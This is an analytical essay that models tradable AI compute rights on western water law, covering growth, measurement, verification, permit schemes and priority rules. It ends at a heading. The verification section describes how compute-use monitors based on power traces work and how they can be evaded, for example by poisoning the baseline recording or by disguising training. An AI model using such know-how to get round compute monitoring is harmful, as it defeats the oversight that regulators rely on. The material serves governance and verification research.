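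The total supply of computing power also depends on the rules for allocating it. A river flows regardless of who holds the rights to it, but if a law gave outsiders first claim on a tenth of every new data centre, owners would treat it as a tax and might build less or build in another country. Supply would take time to respond. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the construction time of the largest data centres at about two years. Chip production is also slow to expand, because one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips and relies on machines from a single supplier, ASML. Supply may be nearly as fixed over a few months as a river's flow in a dry summer, but it can change over several years.

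Rain and snow refill a river for free, but someone has to pay to replace worn-out chips. According to Epoch AI, AI hardware generally lasts for several years, though the exact figure is disputed. Many chips become worse value than newer ones before they break. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate it rises about 3.3-fold in three years. Using older figures for Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI found that a generation tends to supply less than half of their total computing power about four years after its introduction.

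A farm's 1880 water right can attach to the same creek for as long as the creek flows, but a compute right dated 2026 couldn't attach to that year's chips for long. It would have to be a promise to supply a certain amount of computing power, and someone would have to pay for replacement chips. At the $25,000 price Epoch AI uses for an H100, replacing 1,000 of them would cost $25 million, or $5 million a year if chips last five years, before the cost of servers, buildings and electricity. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, though, $3.4 million would buy the same computing power five years later.

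A promise of a fixed quantity of computing power becomes cheaper to keep over time, even though it never expires. However, that quantity may matter less to the holder each year.

### A fixed right in a growing stock

The total supply of computing power is growing, so a right to a fixed quantity of it becomes a smaller share over time. On a shrinking river, such a right becomes a larger share. California's 4.4 million acre-feet are a bigger part of the Colorado River now than they were a century ago.

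A right to a fixed amount of computing power becomes a smaller share of the total as the stock grows. If the stock starts at *S* units and multiplies by *g* every year, a right to *q* units is a share of *q*/(*S* × *g*^*t*) after *t* years. For example, if a stock of 100 units triples every year, the share held by a right to 20 units falls from 20% to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and expected about the same growth in 2026.

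According to Epoch AI's latest figure, from autumn 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. This rate can't simply replace the three in the formula, because it measures growth in additions to the stock, not growth in the stock itself. If the stock tripled to 100 units over the past year, about 67 of those units are new. The next year's additions would be 2.5 times as large, or about 167, and would bring the stock to 267. The year after, additions of 417 would bring it to 683. This calculation ignores retired chips, which Epoch AI considers few so far.

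| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share held by a fixed right to 20 units, if the stock triples | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| The same share, if sales grow 2.5-fold a year | 20% | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Units from a right to 20% of the stock, if sales grow 2.5-fold a year | 20 | 53 | 137 | 345 |

The newer figure makes little difference. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, although it is not statistically significant. Even if the stock only doubled each year, the fixed right would fall to 2.5% of the total after three years.

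The effect can be as strong inside a single company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A team with a permanent right to a fifth of the 2023 total would have held about 5% of the company's computing power after one year and 1.2% after two.

A team with a fixed amount of computing power can still run every job it ran before, even as its share of the total shrinks. That may be enough for a laboratory with a steady programme of small experiments. The fixed amount becomes a problem when the team has to keep up with others. Since 2020, the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose that testing a new model takes a constant fraction of the computing used to train it, and that one test needs 1 unit this year, 5 next year and 25 the year after.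 A fixed right to 20 units a year would cover 20 tests in the first year, four in the second and none in the third.

A right to 20% of the stock would do better, allowing 20 tests in the first year, about 11 in the second and five in the third. The number still falls because training runs have been growing faster than the stock. Such a right is also much more expensive to supply. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year while a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, total spending on chips rises by about 68% a year, and whoever guarantees the percentage must increase their own spending at the same rate.

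Rights defined as percentages also require a pool that someone controls. A company or a public computing programme has one, but nobody can allocate a fifth of the world's chips. Newcomers can receive fixed rights from new capacity as the stock grows, but percentage shares can't total more than 100. Once holders have claimed the whole pool, a newcomer has to buy a share or reduce everyone else's, as in Australia's system of water shares.

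Growth eases the worry that priority would favour the first developers indefinitely. The five developers in the earlier table used a little under two fifths of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If they held fixed rights to that amount and nothing more, their share would fall to about 14% within a year and below 6% within two, assuming total compute grows 2.5-fold each year.

In practice, companies that already hold computing power would claim new capacity too. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own computing power every year, while the world's total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Who can claim each year's new chips matters most in such a market, and a rule that gave them to whoever ordered first would favour the companies with the most money.

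## Can computing power and its purpose be measured?

Any rule about who may claim new chips requires someone to count them. A beneficial use rule would also require someone to know what the chips were doing and why. Cloud companies already measure computing use well enough to bill their customers, but they know much less about what those customers are trying to achieve.

### Chips, chip-hours, operations and results

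People use the word "compute" for at least three quantities: the number of chips a company holds, the number of chip-hours it runs them for, and the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform in that time. The company uses those operations to produce what it actually wants, such as a trained model.

The number of operations is

*N* × *R* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *R* is the peak rate of each chip in operations per second, *u* is utilisation (the fraction of the peak rate that the chips reach on average) and *t* is the time in seconds.

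Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI puts the H100's peak at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The training run therefore uses about 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

| Quantity | In this example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | 10,000 | Whether anyone used them |
| Chip-hours run | 21.6 million | How hard the chips worked |
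| Operations performed | About 6.2 × 10^25 | The precision of the numbers and the quality of the algorithm |
| Result | One trained model | Has no agreed unit |

Small changes in the assumptions can change the estimate considerably. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, estimated that reaching this threshold would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, which is half the 8-bit rate, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Either the study assumed slower chips or about 38,000 H100s would be enough.

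A chip's peak rate depends on the format in which it stores numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the official peaks for the A100, an older Nvidia chip, as 19.5 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit numbers. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore perform up to twice as many operations per hour on the same machine.

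Lawmakers also disagree about which operations to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, found no agreed standard for measuring the compute used in training. Most estimates include only the final large training run, leaving out earlier tests and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data. A compute right would have to count failed experiments too, because they also occupy machines that other people could use.

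### The changing value of an operation

Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer operations. The law journal article cites research from some years ago that found improved algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate continued, four doublings over three years would let 10^24 operations achieve what takes 1.6 × 10^25 today.

As algorithms improve, the holder of a fixed right to computing power would be able to do more with it each year. But everyone else would have the better algorithms too, so the improvements would not help a safety team catch up with the largest developers.

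This progress is a problem for a regulator who wants to limit what AI models can do, because a cap of 10^25 operations allows more capable models every year. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, conclude that such a cap would have to fall over time to cover the same capabilities. Water has no close equivalent, since a better sprinkler helps a farmer grow more with an acre-foot, but not 16 times as much within three years.

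### What outsiders can count

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argued in 2024 that compute is suited to regulation because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large computing sites are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, and an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) apply the same three terms to AI agents that are already running, whose operators can count tokens and running time. They propose that chips run such an agent only within a signed computing budget.

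Detection works best for the largest sites. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Detection is much less reliable below about 10,000 H100 equivalents, because a small data centre resembles an ordinary commercial building.

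Outside estimates can also be quite inaccurate. Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's computing power from the electrical capacity the company had disclosed and, separately, from its reported spending on cloud services. For the end of 2025, the results nearly agreed, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100 equivalents. For the end of 2024, they were 384,000 and 506,000, a gap of about a third. Such estimates can show which developers are largest, but they couldn't establish whether a holder had used 10% more than its right allowed.

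These difficulties would matter most for a national or international limit, where regulators would have to find chips that an owner had not declared. Inside a company or a public programme, the operator already knows where every machine is. Cloud companies are in a similar position with their customers, and *Governing Through the Cloud* describes what their records can show:

| What the provider can record | What it reveals | Do providers collect it already? |
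|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips rented, and for how long | The most operations the customer could have performed | Yes, for billing |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips were busy, and some signs of the kind of work | Yes, for maintenance |
| Activity inside each machine | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Some do |
| The customer's code, data and settings | What the job actually did | No |

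Customers would find it very hard to falsify the billing records, since the provider makes them. The main gap is that a customer may rent from several companies, none of which sees the customer's total use. Someone would have to add up the use recorded by each company, much as a water commissioner needs the readings from every headgate on a stream.

A cloud provider could look up a customer's past use in last year's bills. Water officials have usually had worse records because many western diversions went unmetered for generations, so engineers in water court have to reconstruct past use.

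### What kind of work is a chip doing?

An observer can often tell the general type of a computing job from its chip use and network traffic. Training a very large model typically occupies tens of thousands of chips at a fairly steady rate for weeks, with constant traffic among them and little to the outside world. Serving a model to the public involves many short exchanges with users.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces of its electric current while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and work unrelated to AI, and was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before. It was less reliable when the researchers disguised training,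 but further changes to the detector recovered most of the loss.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to a chip while the chip did the work its operator had declared, then used software to flag any later current that looked different. The software caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds. The method depends on an honest initial recording, because an operator who runs undeclared work during that recording can train the software to accept it.

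The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre behaved the same way, inspectors would face about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would need to combine readings from many chips before questioning anyone. Both experiments used one chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by commercial standards.

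Recognising a type of work is also different from counting operations. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone set only loose limits on the number of operations, because the energy per operation varies. Inspectors can set tighter limits if the operator also declares how the chips are working and lets them check this.

### Checking a declaration

Most proposals for inspection therefore start with the user's own account. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design for enforcing rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla was a well-known language model.) It would work roughly as follows:

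1. Governments track specialised AI chips from the factory, so that owners can't leave some out of their declarations.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that the transcripts account for the saved fingerprints, by repeating parts of the training.

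Random sampling keeps the number of inspections down. If a fraction *f* of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, the probability that a sample of *n* chips misses all of them is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a tenth of the chips took part, a sample of 44 would miss them less than 1% of the time, however many chips the owner had. A run on a very small fraction of the chips would be much harder to catch.

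*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification problem into declared and undeclared use. For declared use, inspectors have to confirm that the developer ran what it said it ran and that the model, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared use, they have to show that known data centres did nothing else and that no large data centre is hidden. The study describes six largely separate ways to gather evidence, including security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic or power, and protection for whistleblowers.

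Part of this is bookkeeping. In the earlier example, the data centre could have supplied 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors confirm declared jobs that used 21 million, at most 600,000 remain for anything else, enough to run about 280 chips for the whole period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. It calls this difficult overall, partly because repeating a job requires a data centre that both sides trust.

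Methods for verifying how computing power is used are far from ready. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify rules on AI with confidence, but many of the necessary devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent. Their study also covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months. A research team with 50 chips is well below that scale, so an outside inspector might have no good way to check how the team uses them.

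### The cost to confidentiality

Inspectors learn most from code, data and model weights, which are also what developers most want to keep secret. Cloud companies normally promise not to look at this material. A public registry of compute rights that required full access to it would be an obvious target for thieves and foreign spies. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without safeguards could concentrate information and power.

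Engineers are working on ways to prove one fact about a computing job without revealing the rest. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that protects a customer's code and data from the company that owns the machine. In principle, the customer could use it to prove that a certain test ran, or that training left out certain data. But *SoK* (2025), a review of these services at the major cloud providers, found that all of them still controlled critical parts of the software that customers have to trust.

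*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic in and out of a data centre as hashes, short codes calculated from the data. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but altered data would produce a different one. An operator could later show that its declared jobs match the recorded hashes. This would give inspectors evidence of what ran, but it wouldn't settle whether the work was allowed.

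All these methods need the user's cooperation. Even when the user's secrets stay safe, someone has to store the records, repeat part of the work and pay for the extra machines. A large developer could afford this more easily than a university group, just as large water buyers can more easily afford hydrologists.

### Why purpose is harder to see

Knowing that a chip is training a model does not reveal what the model is for. Shavit points out that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ, at most, in their code and data. Much safety research also looks like ordinary use from outside. A team that tests whether a model will help a user build a weapon sends it questions and collects the answers, as in any other use of a chatbot.

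Reading the code would help to establish a computation's purpose, but it wouldn't always be enough. A team training a model to break into computer systems might want to test a company's defences or to sell the model to attackers. The code and data could be identical in both cases, and the difference would lie in what the team did afterwards.

Even a well-informed observer can struggle to sort one company's computing work by purpose. Epoch AI could not cleanly separate the computing power that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use for advanced AI and basic research from what supports their parent companies' ordinary business, such as recommending advertisements. A Google executive would know more, but would still have to decide how to classify a project that served both aims.

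The purpose of water use is easier to check than the purpose of computing. Anyone who visits a western farm can see that the water is growing hay, though it is harder to determine how much water the hay needed. A computing operator knows how many chip-hours a job took but may not know what the job was for. In the 1970s, gas regulators lost in court over facts about their customers' equipment, which were much easier to check than a researcher's intentions.

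In public supercomputer programmes, reviewers judge a project's purpose in advance, so the computing centre only has to count the hours used. Although applicants could still run something else, those who want another award have a reason to produce the research they promised. This works for researchers who expect to publish, but a company with secret projects would have to reveal them to reviewers.

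### The unit for a compute right

Chip-hours would be the safest basis for a right among the quantities in the first table. The operator can count them without looking at anyone's code, and they measure what one user takes away from the others.

Measuring rights in operations would reward the wrong behaviour, even though operations look more exact. Suppose two teams each use 100 chips for 100 hours. One has well-written software and reaches 50% utilisation, while the other reaches only 25%. Both keep others off the same number of chips for the same time, but the first performs twice as many operations. If rights were measured in operations, the first team would use up its right twice as fast. If they were measured in chip-hours, both teams would use 10,000, and the first would keep the benefit of its efficiency, unlike the farmer who pipes a ditch to save water.

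A right to computing power would have to specify more than a number of chip-hours. Chips differ so much that the right would have to name a class of chip, and when the operator replaced those chips, someone would have to set an exchange rate based on measured performance. The right would also have to limit how many chips its holder can use at once. A thousand chips for ten hours and ten chips for a thousand hours both come to 10,000 chip-hours, but the first could take over a small cluster. Western water rights deal with this problem by specifying a rate of flow for direct diversions.

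Operations would still be the better unit for a legal limit on training, because a model's abilities depend more on the total arithmetic used to train it than on how long the machines ran. A country with both a cap on large training runs and tradable rights to a shared machine might therefore need two sets of accounts.

Purpose can't serve as a unit, but it could be a condition on some chip-hours, only for holders who agreed to describe their work and let someone check it.

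## How would tradable compute rights with priority dates work?

In 2026, researchers made at least three proposals for tradable permits to use or build computing power. All three follow the cap-and-trade model of carbon markets. None ranks holders by date or draws on water law, so anyone who wants dated rights has to infer the rules from water law and existing ways of sharing computers. The permit proposals are a useful starting point because their designers had to decide who gets the first permits and what holders may do with them.

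### Allowances for running models

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose yearly allowances for running finished models. They want to cut emissions and to help universities and small companies, which can't afford as many chips as the leading developers. They leave out training because they think a limit on it would harm research.

A regulator would give each large user

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

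allowances free of charge. *O* is the number of operations the company performs, *B* is a benchmark for the power an operation should need, and *C* is an adjustment that the regulator can raise for clean electricity or lower for past violations. A company that needs *E* allowances per operation can perform *A*/*E* operations before it has to buy more.

Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of work and the benchmark is one allowance per unit, so both get 100 allowances. If one company needs only 0.8 allowances per unit, it has 20 left to sell or bank for a later year. If the other needs 1.25 per unit, it can do only 80 units of work unless it buys another 25 allowances.

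Bornstein and Bedi prefer this formula to grandfathering, which allots each company a fraction of its past emissions, because grandfathering encourages less investment in efficient technology. They also reject an auction because companies might move abroad to avoid paying.

Trading provably reduces computing under simple assumptions. Suppose a company chooses the number of operations *x* that maximises −*x*^(−*k*) − *ax*. The first term represents the model's errors, *k* describes how quickly more computing reduces them, and *a* is the cost of an operation. The best choice is (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If each operation also uses up an allowance worth *b*, the best choice drops to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). With *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the company performs half as many operations.

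This reduction depends on the price of an allowance, which the proof takes as given. If the regulator hands out too many allowances, the price falls towards zero and the reduction disappears. The formula adds to this risk because it gives more allowances to companies that perform more operations. The total number of allowances therefore grows with the industry unless the regulator keeps lowering the benchmark.

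Bornstein and Bedi also acknowledge the objections that regulation could slow innovation and burden small companies most, and that a country that limits its own developers could fall behind its rivals in a technology that matters for national security.

### Permits weighted by risk

In the World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes limiting training instead. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. For example, a run of 100 units might require 80 permits from a careful developer and 150 from a careless one. The careful developer could sell the permits it saved or use them to train a larger model, so safety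 work would save it money.

The cap would apply to weighted computing power, so the actual amount used could exceed it. If every developer earned a weight of 0.5, 1,000 permits would cover 2,000 units of training. That might be acceptable if the weights measured danger accurately, but evaluators would have to defend the weights against companies with a lot of money at stake. Gas regulators lost similar disputes in the 1970s, even though the facts were simpler.

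Christoph recognises that developers might split a large run to stay below the threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to watch private research. He replies that carbon markets also began badly. The European Union issued too many permits and prices crashed, but regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%.

### Plan A and its critics

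The most ambitious scheme is part of *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says they would trace existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect.

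The countries would also limit growth in the production of computing power and robots to fourfold a year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview about the plan, give the limit as one doubling a year. Companies would need permits to build either. Under the plan, the permits "are sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded", and the revenue would pay for a dividend to citizens. In the scenario, the US limit for 2032 is 5 billion H100 equivalents, about 300 times the world's total at the end of 2025.

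Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka calculate in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) that such permits would work much like a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. Companies would find the permits harder to evade than a tax because they would have to pay before building anything. But a few owners would still hold most of the machines.

Tom Davidson, who is otherwise sympathetic to the plan, makes a more serious objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds back new algorithms but lets chips accumulate, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed, AI systems could use those chips to improve AI in a runaway process known as an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make this process about five times as fast. An explosion that would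 otherwise take a year could therefore take two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (625 times as fast).

The plan would put each country's data centres where the other can destroy them. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, said in the interview with Rodriguez that a renewed race might use ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He wants governments to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. Davidson doubts they would, because they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

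Davidson leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first and slowly improving software. Governments could add chips later if this approach proved dangerous, but would find it very hard to give up chips they already had. He concedes that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that AI developed by adding chips may be easier to understand. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement also prefers heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power, and thinks these alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

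Davidson's argument shows that permits limiting growth would still let the total rise. If the total grew fourfold each year, it would be 64 times as large after three years. Tradable permits could also make a later cut harder, because the companies that bought them would have a reason to oppose it.

Other critics worry about giving governments so much control. Séb Krier, who has worked for the UK government, argues that the caps create "state-administered scarcity rents", profits that exist only because officials keep supply low. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the public could inspect the evidence behind regulators' decisions and that more companies and countries would share power than today. Openness would make favouritism easier to notice, but the officials who set the cap would still influence the value of every permit.

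The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor one another's chips, but not how they would settle disagreements about which uses to allow. A co-author of the plan replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. Priority dates would provide one for dividing a shortage, because everyone would know in advance who has to give way, but they would not help two governments decide whether a new training method is too dangerous.

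Another difficulty is deciding which chips the permits should cover. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan might have to extend the permits to consumer chips, or have those chips redesigned, if their production roughly doubled. Western states left a similar gap when they regulated streams but let people pump the groundwater that fed them.

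### Water rules for a shared pool

All three proposals concern permits to use or build machines. A compute right modelled on a water right would instead entitle its holder to time on machines that someone else controls. A regulator normally issues only as many permits as the cap allows, so priority dates would matter only if it later lowered the cap. In a shared pool of machines, a power cut can reduce supply within minutes, and priority dates would determine which holders lose access to chips.

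The table shows how the main water rules might apply to such a pool. The rules in the last column, including the time limits, are inferences, and no computing centre uses them as a set.

| Rule | Western water law | Inferred rule for a computing pool |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The state grants rights to a public resource | The body that controls the machines grants rights to use them |
| Unit | A rate of flow or a yearly volume | Chip-hours a year on a named class of chip, with a limit on chips used at once |
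| Date | The first real step or the application, if the holder is diligent | The application, if work starts within three months |
| Proof of use | Records of past use, often incomplete | The operator's logs |
| Forfeiture | Five years of non-use in Idaho and Washington | Any part unused for twelve months lapses |
| Transfer | The buyer keeps the date, but a change of use needs approval | The buyer keeps the date, and the operator checks the class of chip and the limit on simultaneous use |
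| Speculation | In Colorado, an applicant needs its own use or a committed customer | The same test for new rights, but not for short leases |

The issuer needs control of the machines so that it can cut off junior holders. It could be a public computing centre or a company's management. Somebody has to pay for replacement chips, so a compute right would probably need an expiry date or a yearly charge. The contract should specify whether the issuer can reduce the right for reasons other than a shortage, so that holders don't face the uncertainty that Los Angeles faced over Mono Lake.

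The limit on simultaneous use would protect other holders when a right is sold, because without it a buyer could use a year's chip-hours in a single month. Water courts deal with a similar problem when a city wants to use a farm's water in a different season. If the buyer accepted the existing limit, the operator could approve the sale without a long investigation, since computing has no return flow that other holders depend on.

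Relation back gave canal builders an early date because construction took years. A research team using existing machines only has to prepare its code and data, so three months should usually be enough. A partner that helps pay for a new data centre may wait about two years for it. As with Colorado's conditional rights, the partner could receive a priority date as of the day it signs the contract, provided it shows regular progress.

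Twelve months is much shorter than the period in any of the water statutes discussed earlier, because chips lose value quickly. It is longer than the four months after which some supercomputer centres begin taking back hours, because those centres make awards for a single year, while a right that lasts several years should survive an ordinary gap between projects. Downtime on the operator's machines should not count against the holder, just as Colorado doesn't presume abandonment when no water was available.

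When part of a right lapsed, existing junior holders would become more secure, and the operator could issue a new right with a current date. An operator could also issue more rights than the pool can supply, as western states do with water. The newest holder would then use whatever capacity the others left idle and would know from the date that this supply was unreliable.

The test for speculation matters most when the operator gives rights away. Without it, a broker could claim the whole pool on the first day and rent it back to the people who need it. A university might still deserve some leeway to reserve capacity for future students, as Colorado's cities reserve water for future residents. Short leases pose less risk because they soon end. Contracts that only track the price of computing power reserve no chips, but Gupta warns in *AI compute has a governance problem* that exchanges are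 rushing to launch them before the rules for governing them have caught up.

### A shortage with three holders

Suppose a computing centre has 1,000 units and three rights holders. A has 400 units with a 2027 priority date, B has 350 with a 2028 date, and C has 250 with a 2029 date. An hour on one unit is worth $2 to A, $3 to B and $6 to C. A power shortage then cuts the centre's capacity to 700 units.

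| Rule | A | B | C | Total value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 400 | 300 | 0 | $1,700 |
| Equal percentage cut | 280 | 245 | 175 | $2,345 |
| Either rule, followed by trade | 100 | 350 | 250 | $2,750 |

Under strict priority, C gets nothing even though it has the most valuable work. An equal cut does better, but A still runs jobs worth $2 while C stops jobs worth $6. Trade solves the problem in both cases. At a price of $2.50, A would rent units to the other two until they had all they wanted.

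The starting rule determines who pays. A can rent out 300 units for $750 an hour under strict priority, but only 180 units for $450 an hour under equal cuts. Such trades can take months or years on a river, but Google's internal market recalculates prices about every minute. A pool with a similar market could adopt priority without losing much efficiency during a shortage.

If the values were reversed, strict priority would direct computing power to the most valuable work without any trading. With work worth $6 to A, $3 to B and $2 to C, it would produce $3,300 an hour, compared with $2,765 under equal cuts. Strict priority also does better if a job needs a minimum number of chips. If A and B each have a job that needs at least 300 units and C has one that needs at least 200, strict priority lets A and B continue, while equal cuts stop all three.

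Growth would make the older dates more secure. Suppose the centre adds 500 units and grants them to a new holder, D, with a 2030 date. Another 30% power shortage would now leave 1,050 units. A, B and C would get their full amounts, and D would get 50. As long as capacity grows and new holders get later dates, early holders will rarely lose anything, even though their fixed amounts become a smaller share of the total.

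### First come or highest bidder

In the example, A is protected because it applied two years before C, regardless of whose work is more valuable. If the centre drops to 700 units for a tenth of the year, C loses about 219,000 unit-hours annually. At $6 each, an earlier date would be worth up to $1.3 million a year to C. If C could rent replacements at $2.50, the date would be worth at most about $550,000 a year, so a market reduces the reward for applying early but doesn't remove it.

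First-come allocation, like grandfathering, rewards companies for what they did in the past. Priority favours incumbents further by putting them at the front of the queue. Companies that knew the rule was coming would probably hurry to claim capacity before they needed it, as critics of western water law say settlers did.

An auction avoids this race. Under Plan A, a company that arrived in 2032 could outbid one that had been building data centres since 2020, and the public would get the money. In the example, an auction during the shortage would give B and C all the units they wanted and leave 100 for A, without anyone negotiating with A. The centre would collect the payments that A would receive under a priority system.

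But bidding favours whoever has the most money, and in AI that is often the incumbents. Under a first-come rule, a small laboratory can get a right by asking for it while some capacity is still free, whereas in an auction it might never win. Once all the capacity has gone, it would have to buy a right under either system. Auctions can be repeated, so an early winner doesn't keep its advantage indefinitely. Rights ranked by date would have to expire to achieve the same result.

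An operator could reduce the race to claim rights in other ways. It could follow the Colorado mining codes and limit how much any one holder can claim from the pool for free. It could also accept applications for, say, three months and give everyone who applied in that time the same date, much as Texas now studies grid requests in batches. Holders with the same date would share a shortage in proportion to their rights.

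### Keeping chips busy to keep a right

Forfeiture makes it risky to hold capacity just to keep it from others, but a holder can satisfy the rule without doing anything useful. Suppose A now needs only 250 of its 400 units. It could run a short program that does worthless calculations on the other 150 all year. If each unit is an H100 and draws about 1.25 kilowatts, this would waste roughly 1.6 million kilowatt-hours, and nobody else could use the chips.

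Some of the water from an over-irrigated field returns to the river, but computing time used on worthless jobs can't be recovered. Those jobs may also be harder to recognise than over-irrigation. Researchers often have good reasons to run thousands of nearly identical experiments, so an operator can't assume that repetitive jobs are fake. The operator could ask for results, but its staff would then have to judge research, and companies with secret projects might refuse.

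Changing the holder's costs seems more promising. The table shows how A would be likely to treat the spare 150 units under different rules.

| Rule | If A leaves the units idle | If A runs worthless jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture, with free use | A risks losing them | A keeps them at almost no cost |
| Forfeiture, with a charge for each hour used | A risks losing them | A keeps them but pays for every hour |
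| A charge for the whole right, used or not | A pays to keep them | A pays the same and gains nothing |
| Banking | A saves the hours for later | A uses up hours it could have saved |

The simplest way to discourage both hoarding and sham use is to charge holders for their whole right, whether or not they use it. At 50 cents per unit-hour, keeping 150 spare units would cost A about $657,000 a year. A would have a good reason to sell them, and the operator would not have to judge anyone's work. However, a university with little money might need a discount, which would bring back some of the original problem.

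Lending could also count as use. A would then rent its spare units to C, which needs them, and would have no reason to run fake jobs. But A could collect rent indefinitely on capacity it got for free and no longer needs. A time limit would address this. Lending might, for instance, protect a right for only two years in any five, much as Colorado disregards reduced water use under an approved programme for up to five years in any ten.

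Banking has the opposite effect to forfeiture, because it rewards holders for waiting. It suits Bornstein and Bedi's scheme fairly well, since a company's electricity use has much the same effect on the climate whether it happens this year or next. Banking works badly for a shared pool, because the centre can't store unused chip-hours and might be unable to supply them when holders claim them later.

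Banking unused permits could also undermine a limit on dangerous training. If a country capped such training at 1,000 units a year and developers saved 150 units in each of three years, they could use 1,450 in the fourth. A regulator worried about the largest training runs would have to let unused permits expire or restrict how many a developer could use at once.

### When priority is worth having

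Priority dates matter only when supply fluctuates. If a shortage cuts the pool in the example from 1,000 units to 700 for a tenth of the year, equal cuts give each holder 97% of its units on average, but none can count on a full supply. Under strict priority, A always gets 100%, B averages nearly 99% and C averages 90%.

That is a good trade if A runs a service that can't stop and C trains models and can pause. Both could plan around the order, and C could pay less for its right because it takes more risk. If all three did similar work and could slow down a little without much harm, equal cuts would be fairer and probably more productive. Priority would also add little if they could always rent replacement chips quickly at a reasonable price, but such chips are least likely to be available during a severe shortage.

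The holders that most need certainty may not be the ones that arrived first. Google puts its public services ahead of training without using dates, and gas pipelines sell firm and interruptible contracts. A computing centre could auction a limited number of firm rights and use dates only to rank the interruptible ones. C could then buy a firm right in 2029, even though A arrived in 2027.

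## Could computing power be reserved for safety work?

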